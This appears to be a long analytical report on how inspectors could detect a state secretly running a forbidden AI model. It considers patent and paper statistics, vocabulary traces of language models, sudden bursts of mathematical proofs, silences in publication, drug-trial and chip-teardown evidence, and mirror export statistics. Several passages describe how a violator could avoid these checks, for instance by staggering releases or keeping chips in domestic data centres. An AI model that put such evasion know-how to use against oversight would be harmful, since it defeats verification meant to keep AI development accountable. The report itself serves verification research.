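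Most hidden inventions would need no secrecy order, because nobody would file for a patent. An inventor who gets a patent must explain the invention publicly in exchange for a monopoly of about 20 years. A company that finds a cheaper way to coat its battery electrodes may prefer to keep it secret, since rivals could copy a published method inside their own factories without anyone noticing. In a survey of American manufacturers published in 2000 by the economists Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh, firms in most industries rated secrecy and being first to market as better protection than patents.

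Any inventions that a state did patent would name human inventors. American courts ruled in 2022 that only a person can be an inventor, and European patent offices take the same view. An application for a material that a forbidden model designed would therefore list the institute's chemists.

### Why more patents need not mean more invention

China's patent office received about 50,000 applications for invention patents in 2000 and about 1.5 million in 2018, more than twice as many as the US patent office. This growth of roughly 21% a year for 18 years, like the surge in Ireland's GDP, involved no hidden AI.

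China was becoming richer and spending far more on research, which explains part of the rise. But local governments were also subsidising applications. Shanghai began in 1999, and most provinces followed. Some applicants divided one invention into several narrow patents or filed ideas of little value. The economists Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi estimated in 2015 that the subsidies had raised patent counts by more than 30%. Applications fell by about 9% in 2019, after regulators acted against low-quality filings, and in 2021 the central government told local governments to end the subsidies by 2025.

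An inspector could concentrate on inventions that applicants also file abroad, where they must pay for translation and foreign lawyers. In 2018, only about one in twenty applications by Chinese residents was filed abroad. Counting only these filings would exclude much of the low-value material, but a state hiding an AI capability could easily file only at home. Permitted AI also makes applications cheaper to draft, which can raise the count without any new inventions.

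Another approach uses the text of the patents to find the important ones. In 2021 the economists Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy published a measure based on the idea that a breakthrough differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. They convert each patent into a list of its words, giving more weight to words that were rare in patents up to that date, and calculate how similar the list is to those of other patents. The importance of a patent is then:

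importance = similarity to later patents ÷ similarity to earlier patents

Suppose the battery patent has a similarity of 0.05 to the patents of the previous five years and 0.15 to those of the next five. Its importance is the second number divided by the first, which is 3. A routine patent with a similarity of 0.10 to both groups scores 1. Kelly and his co-authors treat the top tenth of patents by this score as breakthroughs. Their method works for nineteenth-century patents, which predate systematic citation.

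The method does not shorten the wait much, since the numerator needs years of later patents. If analysts use the next five years, they must wait for applications filed up to January 2035, and the office publishes the last of those in July 2036. They can calculate the denominator as soon as the office publishes the battery patent, and see that it is unlike anything before it. But a worthless idea can also be new, and analysts can tell it from a valuable one only by whether later inventors take it up.

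### Traces in the wording of papers

Papers can appear within days of a discovery, and researchers have already used them to detect AI without anyone's cooperation. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) examined 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for signs of large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind ChatGPT. Its method comes from studies of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic, which compare actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

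For each of 26,657 words, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it in each year. They drew a straight line through the shares for 2021 and 2022, extended it to 2024 to get an expected share, and subtracted that from the actual share. They left 2023 out of the baseline because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could already have affected it. The word "potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, so LLMs were probably used on at least 5.2% of abstracts. The much rarer "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected.

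Kobak and colleagues then measured the gap for words in combination. It was 13.6 points for a group of 291 rare words and 13.4 for a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights". They concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year. An earlier version of the study, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024), used data only to June 2024 and estimated the share at 10% or more.

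These figures are minimums, because an author can use an LLM without using any of the listed words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, raised the minimum with a small change to the arithmetic. Some people would have used the word anyway, so the excess can come only from the remaining papers:

minimum share using LLMs = (actual share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

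In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The gap is 17 percentage points, but the formula gives 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or 25%. By combining many words and using the full text of 1.2 million papers, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of LLMs in 89% of those published that month. Their estimate for 2024 abstracts is 31%, more than double the earlier one, but the two estimates cover different collections of papers.

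The method worked because the AI was public and widely used. ChatGPT's release date was known, so the researchers could take their baseline from the years before it. Hundreds of thousands of authors used it or similar models, and many left in the words these models overuse. The kind of words that spread was also unusual. During the pandemic they were mostly nouns about the disease, while in 2024 they were mostly stylistic verbs and adjectives.

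A secret model would offer none of these advantages. If it wrote 500 of the 1.5 million abstracts that PubMed adds each year, it could raise the share containing any word by at most 0.03 percentage points. Kobak and colleagues treated a gap above 1 point as unusual. A rare word might stand out more. If it normally appeared in 150 abstracts a year and the model used it in all 500 of its own, the total would rise to 650, more than four times the normal number. But an epidemic made "zika" appear 40 times as often as expected in 2017, so an analyst would have to find the cause of every such jump.

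Holzwarth and colleagues also warn that extrapolating the 2018–2022 baseline becomes less reliable each year, since people may copy the style of LLMs or deliberately avoid it. An inspector in 2030 would have to distinguish the forbidden model's text from that of lawful LLMs, and Kobak and colleagues say their method cannot tell one LLM from another. The method also detects only the use of LLMs in writing, so it would miss a discovery made by a secret model if the chemists wrote the paper themselves.

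### A burst of results

A hidden AI could probably appear fastest in mathematics, because a proof needs no laboratory or factory. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results and include claimed solutions to famous problems, one of them open since the 1940s. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

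Independent mathematicians had not verified most of the claims when they appeared. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. A Lean check confirms the argument is valid, but does not show that the result is new or important.

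If a state institute had posted the same manuscripts under its own mathematicians' names, outsiders would have known at once that something unusual had happened. They could have been nearly certain that an AI was involved, because no human team solves hundreds of long-standing problems in fields as far apart as number theory and fluid equations and announces the solutions on one day.

They could not have been as sure which AI was responsible. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Google had also reported mathematical advances. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reported that, shortly before OpenAI's release, Meta said its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window. A lawful model could therefore produce at least a few such results.

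The number of results is a weak guide to the strength of the model, because a secretive institute would publish only its successes. OpenAI's 372 groups from about 4,000 problems suggest a success rate near 9%. A weaker model that succeeded 1% of the time could produce as many results from about 37,000 problems. The computing would not expose the institute either. At three hours per problem, 4,000 problems would take 12,000 hours, or five days with a hundred copies running at once. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* puts the cost of finding ten earlier results at roughly $2,000.

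An inspector could test the institute's story by giving the same problems to every declared model. A model that had produced the results should be able to produce many of them again, even if it first failed on thousands of others. If no declared model could solve more than a few, an undeclared one would become a much more likely source. The inspector would have to use versions trained before the institute published, since later ones might have been trained on the proofs. A failed test would still leave some doubt, because the institute might have used better prompts or more computing. OpenAI itself did not release its prompts or the computing time for each problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat claims about single-agent solutions as unverified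 until others can replicate them.

A careful violator would spread out its releases. If the institute spread 372 results over ten years and a hundred mathematicians, each would publish one about every 32 months, and the institute would look like a good mathematics department. OpenAI, by contrast, advertised its results, which is how outsiders learned that the unreleased models behind them existed. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company found an earlier result, the disproof of one of Paul Erdős's conjectures, while evaluating another unreleased model.

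### A claimed gain that nobody could confirm

Most fields have nothing like Lean, and a reported surge in discovery can mislead experts for months. In late 2024 an economics doctoral student at MIT posted a paper about a large American company that had supposedly given an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 scientists in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more new product prototypes.

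The study seemed to have what an inspector would want: a known start date, a comparison group, and gains at each stage from discovery to product. Acemoglu and David Autor, two of MIT's best-known economists, praised it publicly. They later took concerns about the work to the university, which reviewed it confidentially. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

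An inspector who believed the paper would have set the baseline too high, and might have attributed a 39% rise in patents to lawful AI in a country that had a forbidden model. Conversely, a company or institute that invents a dramatic gain to attract investors or please its ministry could look like a violator. MIT could question the student and ask for the data, but an inspector reading a foreign laboratory's claims might be able to do neither. Products that others can buy and test, such as drugs and chips, are harder to fake.

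### Silence as evidence

A halt in publication can also reveal hidden work. In 1941 and 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov (sometimes spelled Flerov), then an air force lieutenant, followed uranium research in his spare time. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that articles on the subject, which foreign journals had published regularly before the war, had disappeared. He concluded that other countries had classified the work and were building an atomic bomb. He wrote to leading scientists and officials, and in April 1942 to Stalin.

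Flyorov's conclusion was correct, and his evidence was good because papers had been appearing often and fission had an obvious military use. A subject that normally produces ten papers a month will almost never go three months without one by chance. Other causes were harder to exclude. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most physicists had moved to war work, according to The New York Review of Books, and the same might have happened abroad without any bomb project.

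The missing papers also revealed little about how far the Americans had got, and they were not the first warning. In Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian explains that a spy sent Moscow a British report on whether a bomb was feasible in October 1941. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap, and the government did nothing. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after information about German work reached him by another route. The New York Review of Books doubts that Flyorov's letter made a difference by itself. Still, the missing papers and the spy's report were independent, so together they were stronger evidence than either alone.

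Analysts could look for similar gaps today with better records. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) built a database of the people, institutions and research behind China's work on general AI, and proposed a permanent system to monitor it from public sources. With such a database, an analyst could notice if twenty specialists stopped publishing in the same year. They acknowledge that they may have missed an important development in a provincial laboratory. The database also wouldn't show a gap for a scientist who had never published.

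In AI research, however, withholding technical details has become common. OpenAI did not disclose the size, design or training method of GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. An agreement like MIRI's draft would make missing papers even less informative, because it would prohibit much of the research that improves general-purpose AI. Researchers who obeyed would stop publishing on it, and so would those who had moved to a secret laboratory. Missing papers would be more informative in fields the agreement doesn't restrict. If a country's battery chemists stopped publishing while its laboratories kept hiring, an inspector would have a reason to ask what they were working on, though a commercial secret or a military contract could also explain the missing papers.

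## Would new drugs or better chips reveal it sooner?

Outsiders can examine drugs and chips for themselves. Foreign regulators study a drug's trial results before allowing its sale, and anybody can buy a phone and take out its processor.

### From a target to an approved drug

Drug development usually starts with a target, such as a protein whose activity affects a disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on it and test them in cells and animals until they have a candidate for human trials. Phase I trials test safety and dose in a small group. Phase II trials enroll up to several hundred patients to test whether the drug seems to work, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in more patients. If the results are good, the company applies for approval from a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

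According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, the path from target to Phase I often takes three to six years. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives the average length of the later stages for 2011–2020. In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, Chancellor (2024) calculated success rates from 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, each testing one drug against one disease.

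| Stage | Typical time | Share that pass | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to first human trial | 3–6 years | no comparable figure | Perhaps a patent application |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 47.3% | Often a trial registration |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 28.0% | A registration, and sometimes results or a licensing deal |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 55.0% | Results, usually in detail |
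| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91.8% | The decision and much of the evidence |

The four success rates multiply to 6.7%, so about 15 programmes enter Phase I for each one that reaches the market. Other estimates of the time differ somewhat. IQVIA (2026), a health-care data company, put the median length of clinical development at ten years in 2025, and *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* also cites a median of 8.3 years for innovative drugs.

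Outsiders may first learn of a drug candidate from a patent application, 18 months after the company files it. The next sign is usually a public trial registration. Medical journals generally refuse to publish trials that nobody registered in advance, though US law exempts most Phase I trials from registration. A state developing a drug only for its own army could avoid both disclosures, but it could not sell that drug abroad without showing foreign regulators the data.

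Suppose a secret model chooses a target in January 2030 and its chemists work as fast as the best AI companies, reaching Phase I in 30 months. Outsiders could see the trial registration in July 2032. If the trials then took the usual time, Phase II would end in mid-2038 and the drug would reach patients in early 2043. Outsiders would therefore learn of the drug about a year later than they learned of the battery material in the earlier example, and they would not have good evidence that it works until 2038.

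A surge in the number of drug candidates might be noticeable sooner than a single better drug. If an institute that normally starts two human trials a year started twenty, the trial register would show the change by 2032 or 2033. But lawful AI companies also produce candidates quickly. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company, took 12 to 18 months to go from starting a project to having a candidate, across a group of 22 candidates. The usual time is two and a half to four years.

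### What openly AI-designed drugs have achieved

Insilico's lead drug, rentosertib, shows how much of drug development AI has shortened so far. The company used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule, which is meant to treat a lung-scarring disease. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the work from target to candidate took roughly 18 months. Phase I began in 2022, about 30 months after the company identified the target.

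A Phase II trial in China gave the drug or a placebo to 71 patients. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* reports that forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo. Each of the four groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

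Phase III started in September 2026 and should run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*. It will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks. By the time it ends, about ten years will have passed since Insilico identified the target. AI saved the company perhaps one to three years at the start, and trials have taken most of the rest.

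Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is closer to approval. The Japanese company Takeda agreed in December 2022 to buy it from the American start-up Nimbus for $4 billion, after a successful Phase II trial, according to BioPharma Dive. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib* reported that the Phase III studies met all 44 of their ranked secondary goals. In a direct comparison in June 2026, zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in over 35% of patients after 16 weeks, more than 2.5 times as many as Bristol Myers Squibb's rival pill Sotyktu (*Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* (2026)). These are the company's own figures. AJMC (2026) reported that 3% of patients on zasocitinib had serious adverse events, compared with under 1% on a placebo.

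It is disputed whether AI designed zasocitinib. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) forecasts an FDA decision on the drug in early 2027 and lists no approved drug that AI discovered or designed. It notes that Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, a much older technique, and that there is no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered. An inspector will struggle to apply that label to a drug whose makers are hiding their methods, since experts disagree about it even when the makers describe their methods openly.

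Other candidates have failed. Recursion reported limited efficacy for its drug REC-994, and BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug did not work, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes another, a Verge Genomics treatment for the nerve disease ALS that never got beyond an early-stage trial.

Average success rates are more hopeful, at least in Phase I. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, a 2024 analysis found that 21 of 24 AI-designed molecules (88%) had passed. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, gives a rate of 75% for AI-assisted drugs at small companies over the latest three years, counting only programmes in which IQVIA had verified the use of AI.

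The gap between these rates and Chancellor's 47.3%, which an inspector would report as a large anomaly, may come partly from how companies use Phase I. Chancellor also found that the industry's Phase I success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023, partly because companies began to test during Phase I whether drugs work and to drop weak ones sooner. Some AI companies may be using Phase I in the older way, as a safety check. Rentosertib's main Phase I trial, for example, enrolled 78 healthy volunteers, so it could not show whether the drug helps the lungs. If the true pass rate were 75%, at least 21 of 24 molecules would pass by chance about one time in nine.

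The evidence from Phase II is weaker. BioSpace cites the data firm PitchBook, which estimates that AI-focused companies have a 40% success rate, against 29% for the industry. BioSpace also cites a count of only ten completed trials. If the 40% comes from those ten, then ten ordinary drugs would do at least as well about one time in three. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives 45% against the same 29%, also from limited data. Roland found no advantage, perhaps because his comparison group contained only companies of similar size.

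The number of trials an inspector would need can be calculated using the same standards as for productivity, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. If p₀ is the normal success rate and p₁ is the rate with AI, then:

number of trials = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Distinguishing a 40% Phase II success rate from the baseline of 29% takes about 110 completed trials. If a forbidden model doubled the baseline to 58%, about 16 trials would be enough, but even a very productive secret programme would need most of a decade to complete them.

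A much stronger model might predict which drugs will fail before anyone tests them. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reported in October 2026 that the start-up BioinvestGPT had used simulations to forecast five of six prominent trials correctly. The company had sent its analyses to Reuters before the results were known. Random guessing would get at least five right about 11% of the time, so the result is promising but the sample is small. A state with a reliable version could test only the drugs likely to succeed. Its trial register would show few failures and possibly fewer trials, so an inspector who counted only new trials would miss the gain.

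### Why Western companies started buying Chinese drugs

Chinese drug development has already shown the kind of surge an inspector might look for. Companies based in China started 3% of the world's clinical trials in 2013, 14% in 2018 and 28% in 2023, according to IQVIA Institute (2024). Western companies then began to buy the results. Chinese companies were the sellers in roughly 30% of large drug makers' deals worth at least $50 million upfront in 2024, compared with none in 2019, according to DealForma, a database of drug deals. In 2025 the number of deals between Chinese and foreign companies reached a record, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

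Some of these drugs are also very good. In September 2024 the Chinese company Akeso reported that its lung cancer drug ivonescimab kept the disease from progressing for a median of about 11 months, nearly twice as long as Merck's Keytruda, one of the world's best-selling medicines. The trial took place only in China. The American company Summit Therapeutics had agreed in 2022 to pay $500 million upfront for rights to the drug.

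The surge has several ordinary explanations, and policy is the best documented. *Quantitative evaluation and obstacle factor diagnosis of drug regulatory capacity in China* reports that applications for trials of new drugs rose from 1,099 in 2020 to 1,830 in 2021. It attributes the rise to faster official review and to changes in public health insurance that encouraged companies to invest in drugs for cancer and chronic disease. Since 2018, companies in China have been able to begin a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days. That same year, Hong Kong's stock exchange began listing biotechnology companies with no revenue, which gave them a new source of money.

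Many Chinese companies also improved on known ideas, which is less risky than looking for a new target. Ivonescimab, for example, blocks two proteins, PD-1 and VEGF, that earlier cancer drugs blocked separately. Chinese scientists who had trained abroad returned home, trials in China cost less, and Western companies needed new products because the patents on some of their best-selling drugs were about to expire.

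Because drugs take years to develop, some of these explanations are easier to check. Ivonescimab entered its first trial in 2019, so a model trained in 2023 could not have designed it. China's share of trials had grown nearly fivefold by 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release. An inspector can use patent and trial registration dates to rule out a hidden AI's role in any drug that predates the AI. The delay also means that a surge caused by a model first used in 2026 would hardly show in late-stage trials before the early 2030s.

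The number of deals is a poor measure of current activity because it reflects older research. Trial starts by Chinese companies fell in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute, while their deals with foreign companies reached a record. Chinese firms' share of the world's drug developers also rose, from 17% in 2025 to 19% in 2026, according to Li (2026) in *Efforts in drug innovation bear fruit as nation sees record approvals*, an article in the state-owned China Daily.

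Buyers are the outsiders who study these drugs most closely, but they have little reason to ask which tools the seller used. Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, told City News Service that a company buying a finished candidate looks at its effectiveness, safety and advantages over rivals. "They don't care whether it was made using AI or by people," he said. Buyers do examine the AI system when they hire a company to discover a drug from scratch, because then they are paying for the company's methods as well as the drug.

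### From a chip design to a chip on sale

Engineers begin a chip by deciding what it should do and describing its logic in a specialised programming language. Software turns the description into a network of small standard circuits, then places them on the chip and connects them with wires. The team checks the layout and sends it to a factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes masks, which act as stencils for the circuit patterns, and uses them to build the chip on silicon wafers in hundreds of steps over several months. Engineers test the first samples and may have to correct the design and tape out again.

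Taking a new chip from design to sale usually takes two to four years. A processor that a hidden model began designing in January 2030 could be on sale by 2032 or 2033, and a buyer could measure its speed and power use the same day. A drug started at the same time would only be entering Phase I. Before the chip goes on sale, its manufacturer and the suppliers of design software know the most about it, so Scher proposes that inspectors work with both if an agreement restricts research on better AI chips.

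### Taking a chip apart

A teardown is taking a product apart to learn how it was designed and made. With a chip, analysts dissolve the plastic package, photograph the silicon and look for markings. They then cut through the chip and use an electron microscope to measure the spacing of its transistors and wires. Each factory process has its own dimensions and materials, so the measurements usually show which company made the chip and with which process. With much more work, analysts can remove the chip layer by layer and reconstruct its circuits.

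A new chip can be better because its design improved or because the factory can make smaller and more efficient transistors. The two gains multiply:

total gain = gain from the factory process × gain from the design

Suppose a state company's new processor does three times as many calculations per unit of energy as its old one, and a teardown shows that it was made with a newer manufacturing process. If the same change made comparable chips from other companies 1.7 times as efficient, the company's design accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.76 (3 ÷ 1.7).

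Comparing two chips made on the same process removes almost all of the factory's contribution. Nvidia's GTX 680 graphics card of 2012 and its GTX 980 of 2014 both used TSMC's 28-nanometre process. The GTX 680 could do 3.1 trillion calculations a second at a rated 195 watts, and the GTX 980 could do 4.6 trillion at 165 watts, which made it about 1.76 times as efficient. Nvidia's engineers made this gain more than five years before the first commercial AI tools for chip design, so the same figure for the state company would not be evidence of a hidden AI.

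The reverse comparison, one design made in two factories, is rarer. In 2015 Samsung and TSMC both made Apple's A9 phone processor. The teardown firm Chipworks found that TSMC's version covered 104.5 square millimetres and Samsung's 96, so the choice of factory alone changed the chip's area by about 9%.

Even between chips made on the same process, some of the difference may not come from design. Factories keep refining a process after they introduce it, and a company can sell only its best chips or run them at a lower voltage. Specialisation can also be mistaken for an advance in design methods, because a chip that handles only the short, imprecise numbers common in AI will beat a general-purpose chip on AI work.

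### Two Chinese chips that surprised analysts

In July 2022 the Canadian teardown firm TechInsights reported that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, had made a chip with a 7-nanometre process, a generation of manufacturing technology whose name no longer describes any one part of the chip. American export controls and the Dutch government's refusal to license ASML's most advanced machines for China were supposed to keep SMIC well behind this level. The chip came from a Bitcoin miner, a machine that repeats one calculation to earn new coins. The miner had been shipping since July 2021, about a year before the report.

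TechInsights thought the process looked like a close copy of TSMC's. Copying is an ordinary explanation, and it was plausible because SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, had worked at TSMC, and TSMC had twice sued SMIC over trade secrets before they settled in 2009. TSMC had also made its own first 7-nanometre chips without ASML's most advanced machines. The chip proved only a limited capability, because a Bitcoin miner is mostly one small circuit repeated many times and needs little of the dense memory that a phone processor contains.

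Public statements had hinted at the advance before the teardown. In a resignation letter reported in December 2020, Liang wrote that SMIC had finished developing its 7-nanometre technology and could begin trial production the following April. An inspector who took the letter seriously would have known what to look for 19 months before TechInsights published its findings.

Huawei's Kirin 9000S came to light much faster. Huawei put its Mate 60 Pro phone on sale on 29 August 2023 without explaining who had made the processor, three years after American rules had cut the company off from TSMC. Within a week, TechInsights took a phone apart for Bloomberg and concluded that SMIC had made the chip with an improved 7-nanometre process. Analysts bought the flagship phone of a famous company at once, but few people had thought to examine an obscure Bitcoin miner. A chip that a government installs only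 in its own data centres might never reach a teardown laboratory.

The teardown could not show how many good chips SMIC was making or at what cost, because a single phone's chip could have come from a factory that discarded most of its output or from one that worked well. Three weeks later, Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, told Congress that she had no evidence China could make 7-nanometre chips at scale.

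A teardown can also identify the factory that made a chip without showing how the chip reached its owner. In October 2024, TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip that American rules barred TSMC from making for Huawei. TSMC itself found that the processor matched a chip ordered by the Chinese design company Sophgo, and suspended shipments to the company. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

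### AI in chip design

A trace of AI use in a chip's design is not strong evidence of an undeclared capability, because by 2026 AI was a normal part of commercial chip design. Synopsys and Cadence, two of the largest suppliers of design software, sell programs that repeatedly run the layout process with different settings and learn which ones give a faster, smaller or cooler chip. Synopsys introduced its version, DSO.ai, in 2020 and announced in February 2023 that customers had used it in 100 tape-outs (finished designs sent for manufacture). Language models also write hardware code and the tests that check it.

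The H100 contains circuits that AI designed. Nvidia reported in 2022 that it had trained a system to design adders and similar circuits by rewarding it for making them smaller and faster. One of its adders was as fast as the best one from a leading commercial tool and 25% smaller. The H100's architecture includes nearly 13,000 copies of circuits designed this way.

Google's AlphaChip is the most disputed case. In a 2021 paper in Nature, a team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described a system that arranges a chip's large blocks, mostly memory, by placing one at a time on a grid. When all the blocks are in place, another program adds the small circuits, and the system receives a score:

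reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion measures how many wires pass through the same area, density measures how crowded the circuits are, and λ and γ set the weight of each. The system first practised on earlier chip designs. The team wrote that it could then produce, in under six hours, layouts that matched or beat those of human experts. Google says it has used the system in several generations of its AI chips, known as TPUs.

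Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce Google's method and published their results in 2023. They found that simulated annealing, a 1980s technique that makes random changes and keeps mostly the useful ones, generally did better than Google's method on public test designs, as did a commercial tool. They also found that Google's code used initial positions from commercial software. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who worked at Synopsys, argued in 2024 that the Nature paper left out the data and comparisons needed to support its claims.

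Goldie, Mirhoseini and their colleague Jeff Dean replied that the San Diego group had not let the system practice on earlier chips, had used far less computing and had stopped training too soon. The first objection is serious because the system is meant to improve with experience. But Google has not released its TPU designs, so outsiders cannot repeat the most important comparison. Nature investigated the complaints and kept the paper, adding details of the method in September 2024.

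The size of the claimed gain matters more to an inspector than who is right. Google reported that AlphaChip's layouts for 25 blocks of one TPU generation used 6.2% less wire than its human experts' layouts. Wire length is only one influence on a chip's speed and power use, and ordinary redesign improved the efficiency of the GTX cards by 76%. An inspector who measured only performance in a teardown could not detect a gain as small as Google's. A much stronger forbidden model might produce a larger one, but the inspector would still have to show that good engineers with lawful tools could not have achieved it.

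### What a molecule and a chip record about their designers

A chip preserves far more of its design history than a drug does. A small-molecule drug such as zasocitinib has a few dozen atoms. Any laboratory can determine their arrangement exactly, but the arrangement does not show whether a chemist's intuition, a simulation or an AI led to it. A modern processor has billions of transistors, and its layout records thousands of decisions, including which circuits the designers reused and where they put the memory. An analyst might notice an unfamiliar type of adder or an arrangement of blocks that no human designer would normally draw.

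Such an oddity would point to automated design, which lawful companies also use. To connect it to a forbidden model, the inspector would need examples of that model's work to compare, which wouldn't be available if the model is secret. The mathematical test described earlier, giving the problem to every declared model, also works less well here. A declared model might design a different but equally good drug for the same target or layout for the same circuit, so failing to reproduce the original would not show that the model couldn't have designed it.

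Records kept during the work would be more informative than the finished drug or chip. Suppliers of chip-design software could tell inspectors how heavily a company had used their tools, if an agreement required it. A company that designed an excellent chip with hardly any commercial software would have to explain how. If it said it had used a lawful in-house program, inspectors would need to see that program run. Drug companies keep dated laboratory notebooks and lists of the molecules they made and rejected. A chemist who found the right molecule after making 60 compounds, when rivals had needed thousands, would be worth interviewing.

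## Would a surge in exports reveal it?

An industry whose products become much cheaper or better will usually sell more abroad, where foreign customs officers record what arrives. Export figures also come out quickly. China, for example, published its October 2026 figures on 10 November. But a state can keep some products out of these figures by reserving a drug for its army or installing a chip only in its own data centres.

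### How economists measure export success

Market share is a country's exports of a product divided by the world's exports of it. A country that exports $15 billion of batteries when world exports total $200 billion has a share of 7.5%.

In 1965 the economist Béla Balassa proposed an index of revealed comparative advantage (RCA), which shows what a country specialises in:

RCA = product's share of the country's exports ÷ product's share of world exports

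Suppose the country exports goods worth $500 billion in total, so batteries are 3% of its exports. If world exports are $20 trillion, batteries are 1% of them, and the country's RCA in batteries is 3. A hidden AI that helped the factories export 25% more batteries would raise the RCA to about 3.7. But it would also reach about 3.7 if battery exports stayed the same and the country's other exports fell by a fifth, perhaps because oil became cheaper. If the AI raised every export equally, the RCA would hardly change.

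Unit price is the value of exports divided by their quantity. It falls when a manufacturer finds a cheaper method, but also when it accepts a smaller profit or ships smaller models. Economists therefore estimate quality from prices and sales together. If two batteries cost the same and one sells twice as well, buyers probably think it is better. A simple version of the calculation is:

expected sales = old sales × (old price ÷ new price)^σ

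Here σ measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If σ is 4, a 5% price cut should raise sales by about 23%. If sales rise by 40% in a market that has not grown, the extra sales suggest a better product, though better advertising would have the same effect.

### Checking exports against the buyers' records

Mirror statistics are a country's trade figures reconstructed from its trading partners' records. A government can alter its own GDP figures but not the records of dozens of foreign customs services, which have their own reason to check incoming goods because they collect duty on them.

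Comparing Chinese and Hong Kong trade data exposed a false export boom in 2013. China reported that its exports to Hong Kong had risen 93% in the year to March, but Hong Kong recorded much slower growth in imports from the mainland. Analysts concluded that companies were inflating sales to move money past China's currency controls. After regulators intervened in May, growth in China's total exports fell from about 15% to 1%.

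A state hiding a boom would have to understate its exports, and its partners' import figures would then be too high. An inspector could rebuild the true figure as follows:

rebuilt exports = partners' recorded imports ÷ (1 + freight and insurance rate)

The division is necessary because exporters value goods at the port of departure, while importers usually add freight and insurance. UN Comtrade's *Guidelines on Analyzing and Reducing Bilateral Asymmetry* (2019) list this among the main innocent reasons why two countries' records differ. The two countries may also name different partners for the same shipment. If batteries travel from China to Germany through Rotterdam, China may record an export to the Netherlands while Germany records an import from China. Some countries count goods when they cross the border, and others only when they leave a customs warehouse. Shipping times and differences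 in product codes also cause mismatches.

Re-exports are goods that a country imports and then sends on largely unchanged. The OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) calls them the largest source of distortion in goods trade statistics. Global Financial Integrity, a Washington research group that looks for illicit money in trade data, adjusts for re-exports through Hong Kong and estimates freight costs with a statistical model that uses geography, infrastructure and prices.

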